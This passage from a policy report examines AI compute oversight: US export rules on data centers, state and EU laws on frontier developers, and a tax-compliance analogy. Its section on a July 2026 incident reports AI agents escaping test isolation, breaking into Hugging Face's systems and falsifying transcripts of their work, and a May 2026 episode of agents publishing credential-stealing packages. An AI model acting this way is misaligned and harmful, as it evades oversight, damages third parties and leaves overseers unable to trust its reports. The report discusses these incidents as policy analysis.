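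BIS therefore needed information about the data centers' customers. It first approved the companies that run the data centers, later dropped that approach, and now requires chip sellers to collect evidence about who rents the chips.

### Approving data centers in advance

An exporter of controlled goods normally needs a license for each transaction. Under the validated end user (VEU) program, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a buyer in advance, and suppliers can then ship to that buyer without separate licenses. In October 2024, a BIS rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, opened the program to data centers. Approved data centers got a more predictable supply of chips, and BIS could attach conditions that continued after delivery.

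Three months later the Biden administration built this program into a much larger system, the AI Diffusion Framework, also called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and for small orders. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the framework split data-center approval into two programs because different companies may own a data center's building, own its chips, guard the site, protect the network or use the computing power.

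| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries | Companies headquartered anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries |
| What an approval covered | Data centers around the world, except in arms-embargoed countries | Data centers in specified locations, up to a specified size |
| Limits on location | At least 75 percent of controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group | The locations and size in the approval |

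A company with universal status that owned a million identical AI chips would have had to keep at least 750,000 of them in the United States and the allied group, and could have put at most 70,000 in any other single country. To place the remaining 250,000 outside the group, it would have needed to spread them across at least four countries.

In its published conditions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measured these shares by the chips' total processing performance (TPP). It included chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries, so a company couldn't avoid the ceiling by dividing its chips among affiliates. A company also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one, and BIS could respond by adding further conditions or requiring a license.

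These ceilings kept most computing power in friendly countries, but a company could satisfy them no matter who rented its computing power. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the framework would also have required enhanced controls and know-your-customer checks from companies that wanted more computing power. The government would have approved the data center operators, who would have checked their own customers.

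### Customer checks after the framework was dropped

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the decision followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies. But the text stayed in the regulations, and a copy on the trade website CustomsMobile still contained the VEU conditions in late August 2026. Morgan Lewis warned data center developers not to rely on the non-enforcement policy for long-term planning, because this or a later administration could start enforcing the rules again.

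According to Morgan Lewis, the administration continued to apply many of the framework's controls and customer checks through agreements with particular countries or as conditions in individual cases. This let officials fit the terms to each project but made it harder for other companies to predict which checks they would face.

In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS also told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Ten megawatts would power about 8,000 H100 chips at the cluster power use given earlier, not counting cooling and other equipment. The guidance focused on large data centers, but a Chinese company could rent a small part of one.

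In January 2026, a new rule made exports of H200-class chips to China conditional on customer verification to prevent unauthorized remote access. Because the buyer could be Chinese, this check had a different purpose from one at a data center in Malaysia. BIS might be willing to supply a Chinese internet company but not a military laboratory that rents computing power from it. Once the chips are in China, BIS would have to rely on the company to turn the laboratory away and would have little means of finding out whether it had.

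### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already obey it, though BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Framework and, with it, the data-center VEU program. The general VEU program for other buyers remains.

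The central provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a license to export advanced AI chips or servers, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when the person doing so knows that:

1. the items are going to a data center, anywhere in the world;
2. the data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP; and
3. that access is provided to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

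The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS reviews each application individually, and the usual license exceptions don't apply.

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

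An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. National Law Review uses the exact figure, 15,832, and calculates that 758 H100 or H200 chips exceed the threshold. It takes only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, so customers will reach the threshold with fewer chips as chips get faster.

The 758 H100s would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which the May 2025 guidance recommended a closer look. The section 744.24 threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that each recipient could have imported every year under the AI Diffusion Framework's exception for small orders. But that exception counted new shipments, while section 744.24 counts the computing power that restricted companies can use.

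Because TPP is a speed, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier training examples, a customer using 757 H100s for three years would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations without exceeding the threshold. A customer renting 758 would exceed it, even if it used them for only a week and performed about 2 × 10^23 operations. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, which adds up a customer's total use, the first customer would instead count as the larger user. The rule's method is easier to apply, because a data center can count the chips before the customer starts work.

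An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips between buildings. Access at "linked data centers" counts together if their networks let them operate as one, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the text doesn't settle whether an operator must also combine different customers' access. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s, each is well below 12 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. Whether a data center with many small Chinese customers needs a license could therefore depend on whether their access is combined.

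### What sellers have to find out

Under an ordinary knowledge test, a chip seller that wants the sale has good reason not to ask who will rent the chips. Note 3 to section 744.24 prevents this by requiring the seller to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers. These checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The seller must be able to show the information to BIS.

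If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, the regulations presume that the seller knows of a restricted use. The seller must resolve the doubt before it ships the chips.

The presumption doesn't solve the problem of false information, though. A data center that hands over complete records has met the seller's request, even if a front company supplied some of the details. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a seller can't ignore obvious signs of deception. But the seller and the data center both want the sale to go through, and neither has much to gain from investigating a plausible customer more thoroughly than the rule requires.

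The rule can also apply because of whom the data center's customers serve. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the license requirement applies if the seller has reason to know that an unrestricted customer is training AI models for a Chinese company, helping to train them, or providing models to one. A software company in Singapore could bring a data center within the rule by serving a client in Shanghai. The data center may have no contract with that client and no way to identify it from usage records. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that operators may have to rewrite their contracts to get this information, and that their customers may have to do the same with their own clients.

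### An example: 2,000 chips for a data center in Japan

Suppose an American supplier sells 250 servers, each with eight H200 chips, to a Japanese company that runs a data center in Osaka. The 2,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 31.7 million. Exporting them to Japan doesn't in itself require a license, so the supplier has to consider only how the data center will use the chips.

The supplier asks for the Japanese company's customer checks, which show that most customers are Japanese banks and manufacturers. One customer, a games company with a parent in Shenzhen, plans to rent 400 chips. Those chips total 6.3 million TPP, so the supplier can ship without a license. The supplier keeps the records and, as Jones Day explains, must tell the Japanese company that it will need a license if it later gives restricted customers more than 12 million TPP.

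Six months later the games company asks for another 400 chips. It would then have access to 800, or 12.7 million TPP. The Japanese company must now get a license from BIS before it agrees, although the chips will stay in the same racks under the same owner. BIS regards the change of use as a transfer within Japan. Whoever holds the chips must get the license, even a company that took no part in the original export.

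Small changes to the example can alter the result:

| Change | Result under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| The data center won't disclose its customer checks | The seller presumptively knows of a restricted use and can't proceed without a license unless it resolves the doubt |
| The second 400 chips are in Tokyo, at a linked data center | The operator needs a license |
| The second 400 chips go to another Chinese-owned company | Unclear |
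| The renter of all 800 is a Singapore company training a model for a client in Shanghai | The operator needs a license if it knows about the client |
| The games company uses all 800 only to recommend products to shoppers | No license, but BIS must receive a report |
| The data center is in Malaysia | The seller needs a license for all the chips from the start |
| The data center is in Oregon | The rule doesn't apply |

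The exemption for product recommendations covers only systems that rank, filter or suggest existing content. A company that also used the 800 chips to generate product descriptions would lose the exemption. Online retailers may find it hard to avoid losing it, because the same chips can run both kinds of software.

The result for Malaysia comes from a separate part of the rule, which requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS thinks buyers in these countries are more likely to divert the chips. Holland & Knight also reports a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which isn't in BIS's summary of the rule.

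Buyers with an American parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to another article in National Law Review (2026), the reports name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further end users, and give the number of chips and their TPP. BIS receives these reports automatically, whereas section 744.24 mainly requires the seller to keep customer records in case BIS asks for them. American companies get no comparable exemption from section 744.24. An American company that runs a data center in Singapore and rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company needs a license like any other operator.

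### Why data centers in the United States are outside the rule

The same American company would not need a license under this rule if it kept the 800 chips in Oregon and rented the Chinese customer the same computing power from there. Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within a foreign country, and installing a chip in the United States is neither.

One possible justification is that American authorities can investigate a data center in Oregon more easily than one in Malaysia. They can obtain a warrant, question its employees or seize its records. But these powers are useful only after someone has reason to suspect a customer. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register would have given investigators a starting point by requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

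Section 744.24 would therefore apply to a case like that of Shenzhen University, which used restricted chips through Amazon Web Services, only if the machines were outside the United States and the threshold was exceeded. If the machines were in the United States, neither Amazon nor its chip supplier would have needed a license under the section.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS derives most of its power over chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The strongest part of the rule is the license requirement at the time of sale, because BIS already licenses chip exports and often bases its decision on how the buyer will use the chips. A seller that knows its chips will serve a Chinese company is still exporting a physical product, so the new requirement changes the conditions of a transaction that BIS already controls. BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing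 controls".

BIS has a weaker legal basis for regulating a data center that received its chips legally and later takes on a new customer. No chips cross a border, and the customer receives only the results of calculations. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised companies that "[t]he service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the export regulations. BIS now treats the change in how the data center uses its chips as a transfer of the chips, which avoids calling the service an export. A court would have to decide whether this counts as a transfer when the chips have neither moved nor changed hands.

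The Remote Access Security Act would extend chip controls to rented access and was meant to give BIS clearer authority. BIS supported the bill, and Congress has described it as an expansion of BIS's powers, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale infers that BIS had believed it needed a change in the law.

BIS could answer that agencies sometimes support bills to remove doubt about powers they already have. That answer is less convincing because BIS had previously advised cloud companies that the service was outside the regulations, and many presumably relied on that advice. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass the bill, its supporters will have to start again in the next one.

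BIS's most doubtful claim is that the October 2023 phrase "for an entity" has always covered a data center if a restricted company was its only remote user or used more than 50 percent of its computing power. BIS advises companies that violated this requirement to report themselves. This older test has no minimum size, so it can apply where section 744.24 doesn't. For example, a data center with 500 H100s that rents 300 of them to a Chinese company provides only 4.7 million TPP, well below the new threshold. But the Chinese company uses 60 percent of the data center's computing power, so under BIS's reading the supplier needed a license for those chips.

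BIS's interpretation has some support, because the word "for" can reasonably include acting on someone's behalf. But the passage that Holland & Knight quotes from the older regulation contains no percentage, and companies had little reason to guess that 51 percent was forbidden while 49 percent was allowed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data center projects significant but contestable.

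Data centers that already provide restricted customers with "significant" computing power must have a license by February 17, 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that applying by then isn't enough, and that the rule doesn't define "significant". WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a license would lift, although BIS seems to regard the 12-million threshold as "significant".

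Government agencies may also disagree about the policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split between agencies. If BIS officials have doubts about the rule, they may enforce it less vigorously, but it is too early to know.

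### Enforcing customer checks through the supply of chips

Even if a court limited BIS's power over rentals, foreign data centers would have a strong reason to comply. Under the rule, those that continue to serve restricted customers without a license may "face future export restrictions". Most operators need a regular supply of new American chips to stay competitive, and BIS can block exports of those chips even if it can't regulate rentals.

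The main difficulty in applying customer verification abroad is that the United States can't easily license or inspect every cloud company in the world. But nearly all of them buy chips that American companies designed, so under the 2026 rule BIS puts pressure on the chip sellers, who then demand that data centers check their customers.

The change from the VEU program to this rule also changed what the government checks. A license decides whether a particular shipment of chips may go ahead, approving an operator shows whether BIS trusts the company that runs the machines, and checking renters shows who uses them. A careful operator with excellent security could win approval and then rent 5,000 chips to a developer in Shanghai. A check of renters would find nothing wrong at a poorly secured data center that serves only local hospitals, even though thieves could easily steal the hospitals'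 data or models.

BIS gave up an organized way of examining operators when it removed the data-center VEU program. The universal program would have given officials notice before a company moved chips to another country, and it capped the share of computing power that a company could place outside the allied group. The new rule, which focuses on renters from restricted countries, is better suited to stopping remote access. But officials lose some of the information that would help them judge whether an operator's customer records are reliable. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence restores only the information about which chips an operator has.

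The three tests could work together. BIS could approve operators that met security standards and let them buy chips more easily in return for regular reports on their largest customers. The January 2025 framework came closer to this than the current rule does, but the government never enforced it, so there is no evidence of whether operators would have checked their customers honestly.

The rule also wouldn't show BIS everyone who is building powerful AI. If a British company used 100,000 chips in Norway to train the largest model yet, section 744.24 would require no license as long as the company was neither Chinese-owned nor working for a restricted customer. The data center would have checked the company's ownership and could provide the records, but it wouldn't have to tell BIS how large the training run was. To use the same system for general oversight, BIS would have to add a threshold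 for customers of every nationality and require data centers to report who exceeded it.

The pressure from export rules works only on data center operators that want American chips. If Chinese companies lose access to those operators' data centers, they have more reason to rent from operators that use Chinese chips, even if those chips are slower. Operators that use Chinese chips have less to lose by ignoring BIS, and an American seller can't make customer records a condition of sale for a company that buys nothing from it.

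## Licensing and reporting duties for AI developers

Export rules can reveal who rents computing power, but only the developer knows what it is training, how the model performs in tests and what safeguards it has. Rules for developers let a government ask for this information directly. These rules are often called licensing, although most don't require developers to get permission.

### Permission, registration, disclosure and audit

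A developer that needs a license must apply for permission and show that it meets certain conditions, and the government may refuse. Registration requires only that the developer tell the government that it exists, who owns it and whom to contact. A safety framework explains how the developer will assess and reduce the risks of its models, and laws that require one usually also require reports of serious incidents. In an outside audit, someone independent of the developer checks whether it has done what it promised.

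Suppose a company starts a three-month training run on March 1, uses the finished model internally for six months and releases it on December 1. If it needed a license to train, officials would examine its plans before March 1 and could stop the run. If it only had to register, officials would know about the company by March 1, but not necessarily about the run. If it had to publish a framework, they would know how it intends to test its models, but they might not see the results until December. An auditor who comes once a year might not look at the model until after its release.

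### The case for licensing

Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* and considered applying it at two stages. A developer would need a deployment license before releasing a new model widely. This kind of license has more precedent in other high-risk industries, but they thought it might be inadequate for models that could cause large-scale harm, and suggested adding a development license. To get a development license, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

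*Certified Safe* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing requirements. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, also called for a licensing regime. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed making licenses conditional on testing, risk management and incident reporting, and having a regulator that could audit applicants.

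The main objection is that licensing could burden developers more than the risks justify. Anderljung and colleagues raised it themselves and said it might apply to licensing the models of 2023. They thought licensing might become warranted once the potential threat to public safety passed a high threshold of severity. The burden would depend largely on how long officials took to decide. Leaving 32,000 rented chips idle for 60 days would cost a developer about $260 million at the 2024 price used earlier. A developer that knew the schedule in advance could use the chips for other work.

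Officials would also have to know what to ask for. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) prefers mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against licenses that specify particular tests, but a weaker one against the conditions Anderljung and colleagues suggested, because security against theft and a register of incidents will still be useful as models change.

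### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should regulate large developers as companies. They reject the two options lawmakers have long debated, which are regulating AI models and regulating the ways people use them.

One advantage of attaching duties to the developer rather than to particular models is that they don't lapse between models or depend on which model caused a problem. California's reporting duty does depend on the model, because it covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that nobody outside OpenAI can tell from public data whether the model mainly responsible for a serious security breach in July 2026 was above that threshold. The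 institute expects better algorithms to produce models below the threshold that surpass today's best, and recommends that developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

The main objection to regulating by company is that size is an unreliable sign of danger. A startup can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it sells anything, so a threshold based on revenue would miss it, while one based on compute spending would cover it. Neither threshold would cover a small company, which could build a specialized biology model that is more dangerous than a large company's chatbot.

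Training compute remains an attractive way to decide which developers to regulate. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. A compute threshold also links rules for developers to rules for computing infrastructure, because both can use the same unit.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers. Each law either combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold or closely follows a law that does. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated.

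Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

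A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company identifies models that could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

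All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours.

Developers only have to describe in their frameworks whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. California officials don't decide whether a framework is good enough. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

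*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, describes this as the central weakness of such laws. According to ARI, all three leading AI companies have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it. A publication duty at least makes such a retreat visible, but that helps only if customers, investors or legislators respond.

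The penalties are also small, up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue and about 0.26 percent of the cost of the $390 million training run in the earlier example. The act's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a startup that trained a 10^26 model before earning much revenue would have to report incidents but wouldn't face this penalty for failing to do so.

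New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds and many of its duties but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

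New York also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, a stricter threshold than the 25 percent that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers. The act doesn't require the statement to list models or training runs, but the new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the act can ask for more information.

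Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to undergo annual compliance audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must have relevant expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, and the state may publish a list of compliant developers (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

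An audit gives the government a source of information other than the developer, but an audit of compliance doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer could pass by following a weak framework. The auditor also has to know which models exist, and a developer that hid a training run from the government might hide it from the auditor too.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because the leading developers operate across the country. Congress could still replace them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would cover developers of models above 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports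 that Trahan released an outline in November that would keep more protective state laws in force.

Industry wants one set of rules for all 50 states, while some state legislators want to keep the freedom to respond to new risks. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of a proposal to block state laws for three years, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

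### The EU's duties and the White House accord

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, which serves as a form of registration. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

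The Commission can also revise the threshold without new legislation. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with California, where the law requires only an annual reassessment. But the EU act applies mainly to models placed on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that a company uses only internally.

The US federal government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary program for reviewing frontier models before release. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The signatories include the companies behind all five leading developers in Epoch AI's estimates. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

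The AI Responsibility Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment and to have an internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator, check that its controls work. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and tests.

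| Rule | Who has duties, and what triggers them | What the developer must disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties require revenue above $500 million | Framework, release reports, summaries of internal-use risks, incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general can sue |
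| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same thresholds | Much the same, plus ownership; incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with major duties from 2028 | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure statement, framework, release reports, incidents | Independent auditor each year; state emergency management agency |
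| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations on the EU market | Notice of the model, documentation, serious incidents | AI Office |
| White House accord, voluntary | Six companies, because they signed | Reports to a committee of the company's own board | Outside auditor or evaluator that the company works with |

None of these rules requires a license to train a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks instead. Lawfare says the executive branch is considering another option, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise it, and members could appeal to that agency and then to the courts. The organization could write rules faster than Congress, but critics worry that the industry would control it or that its rules would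 stifle development.

### What the developer knows and who can confirm it

A developer knows things that a cloud provider can't learn from its invoices, such as whether a model is being trained on DNA sequences or novels, what dangerous help testers were able to get from it, and what the company changed as a result. A rule for developers is therefore much more useful than a rule for providers when deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

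Regulating developers directly is less useful for finding them. The secret group in the earlier example rents 32,000 chips for 90 days to complete a 10^26 run. If it trained slightly above the threshold in California, it would have legal duties from the day it began, because the definition covers anyone who has started such a run. But it would have no reason to announce itself. If it had little revenue, it wouldn't need to publish a framework, and its first public document would be due only when it released the model. New York's registration duty wouldn't apply either, because only large developers have to file. The group's cloud provider, however, would have known about the chip order before the run started.

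California's legislature recognized part of this problem. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the act's definitions each year, to aim for ones that "are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The compute threshold comes close to this because a provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used. But the act doesn't require providers to report those estimates to the state, so officials have no provider data to compare with developers' reports.

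Even when the state knows about a developer, it depends largely on what the developer chooses to examine and report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's summaries of internal-use risks cover only the assessments the company decides to carry out. A company that assesses less has less to report. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Research on tax compliance also gives some reason to doubt self-reports in general.

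Employees can supply some of the missing outside evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee may know about a failed safety test that no cloud provider could detect. But this protection helps only when someone objects and is willing to risk their job, so it can't replace regular records.

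### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Institute for Law & AI says the incident involved about 1,200 agents (copies of the models carrying out tasks on their own), about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

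This is a difficult case for supporters of customer verification, because the danger came from what a well-known customer's models did during a test. Every provider that supplied OpenAI with compute knew who the customer was. OpenAI had no hidden owners to trace, and a cybersecurity test is a legitimate purpose. A warning based on the amount of compute wouldn't have helped either, since OpenAI is one of the world's largest users and providers expect it to use a great deal.

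The developer laws would have given officials only limited help. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but the institute doubts that the AI Act clearly required it to. The act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which lawyers have tended to read as physical property, and nothing physical was damaged. The Commission's guidelines also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. In addition, the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The duty to report was easier to establish because a model that OpenAI released that month was also involved.

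California's law has a similar gap. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a company may find hard to judge. The governor has since issued an executive order asking state agencies to recommend a definition that covers incidents like this one.

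Governments also can't rely on developers to report incidents when the law is unclear. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to the institute, OpenAI didn't report the incident to the AI Office. The institute recommends that California require reports of specific events, such as a model's autonomous cyberattack, whether or not they cause harm. It also recommends letting the state compel records and testimony, and requiring developers to preserve evidence for five years.

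A license might have prevented the incident if its conditions had required better isolation during tests. But officials would have had to anticipate this kind of failure and confirm that the isolation worked, which OpenAI itself had failed to ensure. Auditors checking beforehand would have faced the same difficulty.

Supporters of cloud oversight can reply that a provider's records could still help investigators reconstruct what happened, which is the record-keeping role Heim and colleagues proposed for providers. If a test runs on rented machines, the provider may have records of which machines were active, when, and how much data they sent to the internet. These records would be especially valuable in a case like this one, where some of the agents falsified the transcripts of their own work. Even an agent that can alter its developer's logs would have to break into the provider's systems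 to change those records.

The reply is reasonable, but it supports keeping records more than checking identities. The records could help establish when an attack began and how large it was, but they normally wouldn't contain the agents' messages or show why the agents acted as they did. The institute's proposal to preserve evidence for five years covers only developers, so a provider would need a similar duty to keep its records, at least once it learned of an incident.

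## What tax compliance shows about third-party reporting

In third-party reporting, another party to a transaction also reports it to the tax office, as when an employer reports each worker's wages. Economists have found that people declare nearly all the income that someone else reports and much less of the rest. Supporters of cloud oversight hope for a similar effect when a cloud provider can confirm or contradict what a developer tells the government.

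### Why a second report changes the calculation

In the standard economic model of tax evasion, which dates from 1972, taxpayers weigh the money they could keep against the risk of punishment. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, use a version of it for companies. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, it reduces to:

expected gain per dollar of tax evaded = (1 − p) − p × θ

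Here p is the chance that the tax office catches and punishes the evasion, and θ is the penalty per dollar evaded, on top of the tax owed. Suppose the penalty is 50 cents per dollar and the office catches 2 percent of evaders. The expected gain from evading a dollar of tax is then 97 cents, so the model predicts far more cheating than most rich countries have.

A second report raises p, the chance that evasion is detected and punished, for the items it covers. A computer can compare the employer's figure with the worker's, so the tax office notices a shortfall without sending an auditor. If p rises to 95 percent, evading a dollar brings an expected loss of more than 40 cents. But p stays low if the office can't act on the shortfalls it notices.

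### The Danish audit experiment

The best-known test of this idea is *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which used a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

Tax offices normally audit returns that look suspicious, which contain more evasion than average. Because the study used a random sample, the researchers could estimate evasion among Danish taxpayers in general.

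The working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2010) estimates that Danes evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and 37 percent of self-reported income. The published article's figures differ somewhat but show the same pattern. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so these rates imply that Danes evaded tax on about 2 percent of their total income. About 87 percent of the hidden income was in the 5 percent that third parties did not report.

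The title asks whether Danes are unwilling or unable to cheat. The gap between the two rates suggests that most are unable to, since a generally honest population would have declared both kinds of income accurately. But people who want to evade tax may choose self-employment, so the two rates could partly reflect different kinds of people. Comparing the rates alone can't rule this out.

### Misreporting in the United States

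*Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), shows a similar pattern. Taxpayers misreport 1 percent of income when someone else reports it and also withholds the tax, as employers do with wages. The rate is 6 percent when someone else reports the income but withholds nothing, and 55 percent when there is little or no outside reporting, as with the earnings of people who run their own businesses. Income in this last category accounts for $179 billion of the projected $696 billion in tax that Americans didn't pay voluntarily and on time.

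The American and Danish rates aren't directly comparable because the IRS adds an allowance for evasion that auditors miss, as its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains. The three rates come from returns for 2014 to 2016, and the 2022 projections assume that people's behavior hasn't changed since.

The IRS had scheduled its next tax gap update for fall 2025, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that the 2022 projections were still the latest in November 2026.

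### Buyers and sellers in Chile

An employer has no strong reason to lie about a worker's wages, but two companies might agree to hide a sale between them from the tax office. Value added tax (VAT) discourages this. A company pays VAT on its sales minus its purchases and needs receipts to deduct the purchases, so the buyer wants a record of the sale even if the seller would rather hide it.

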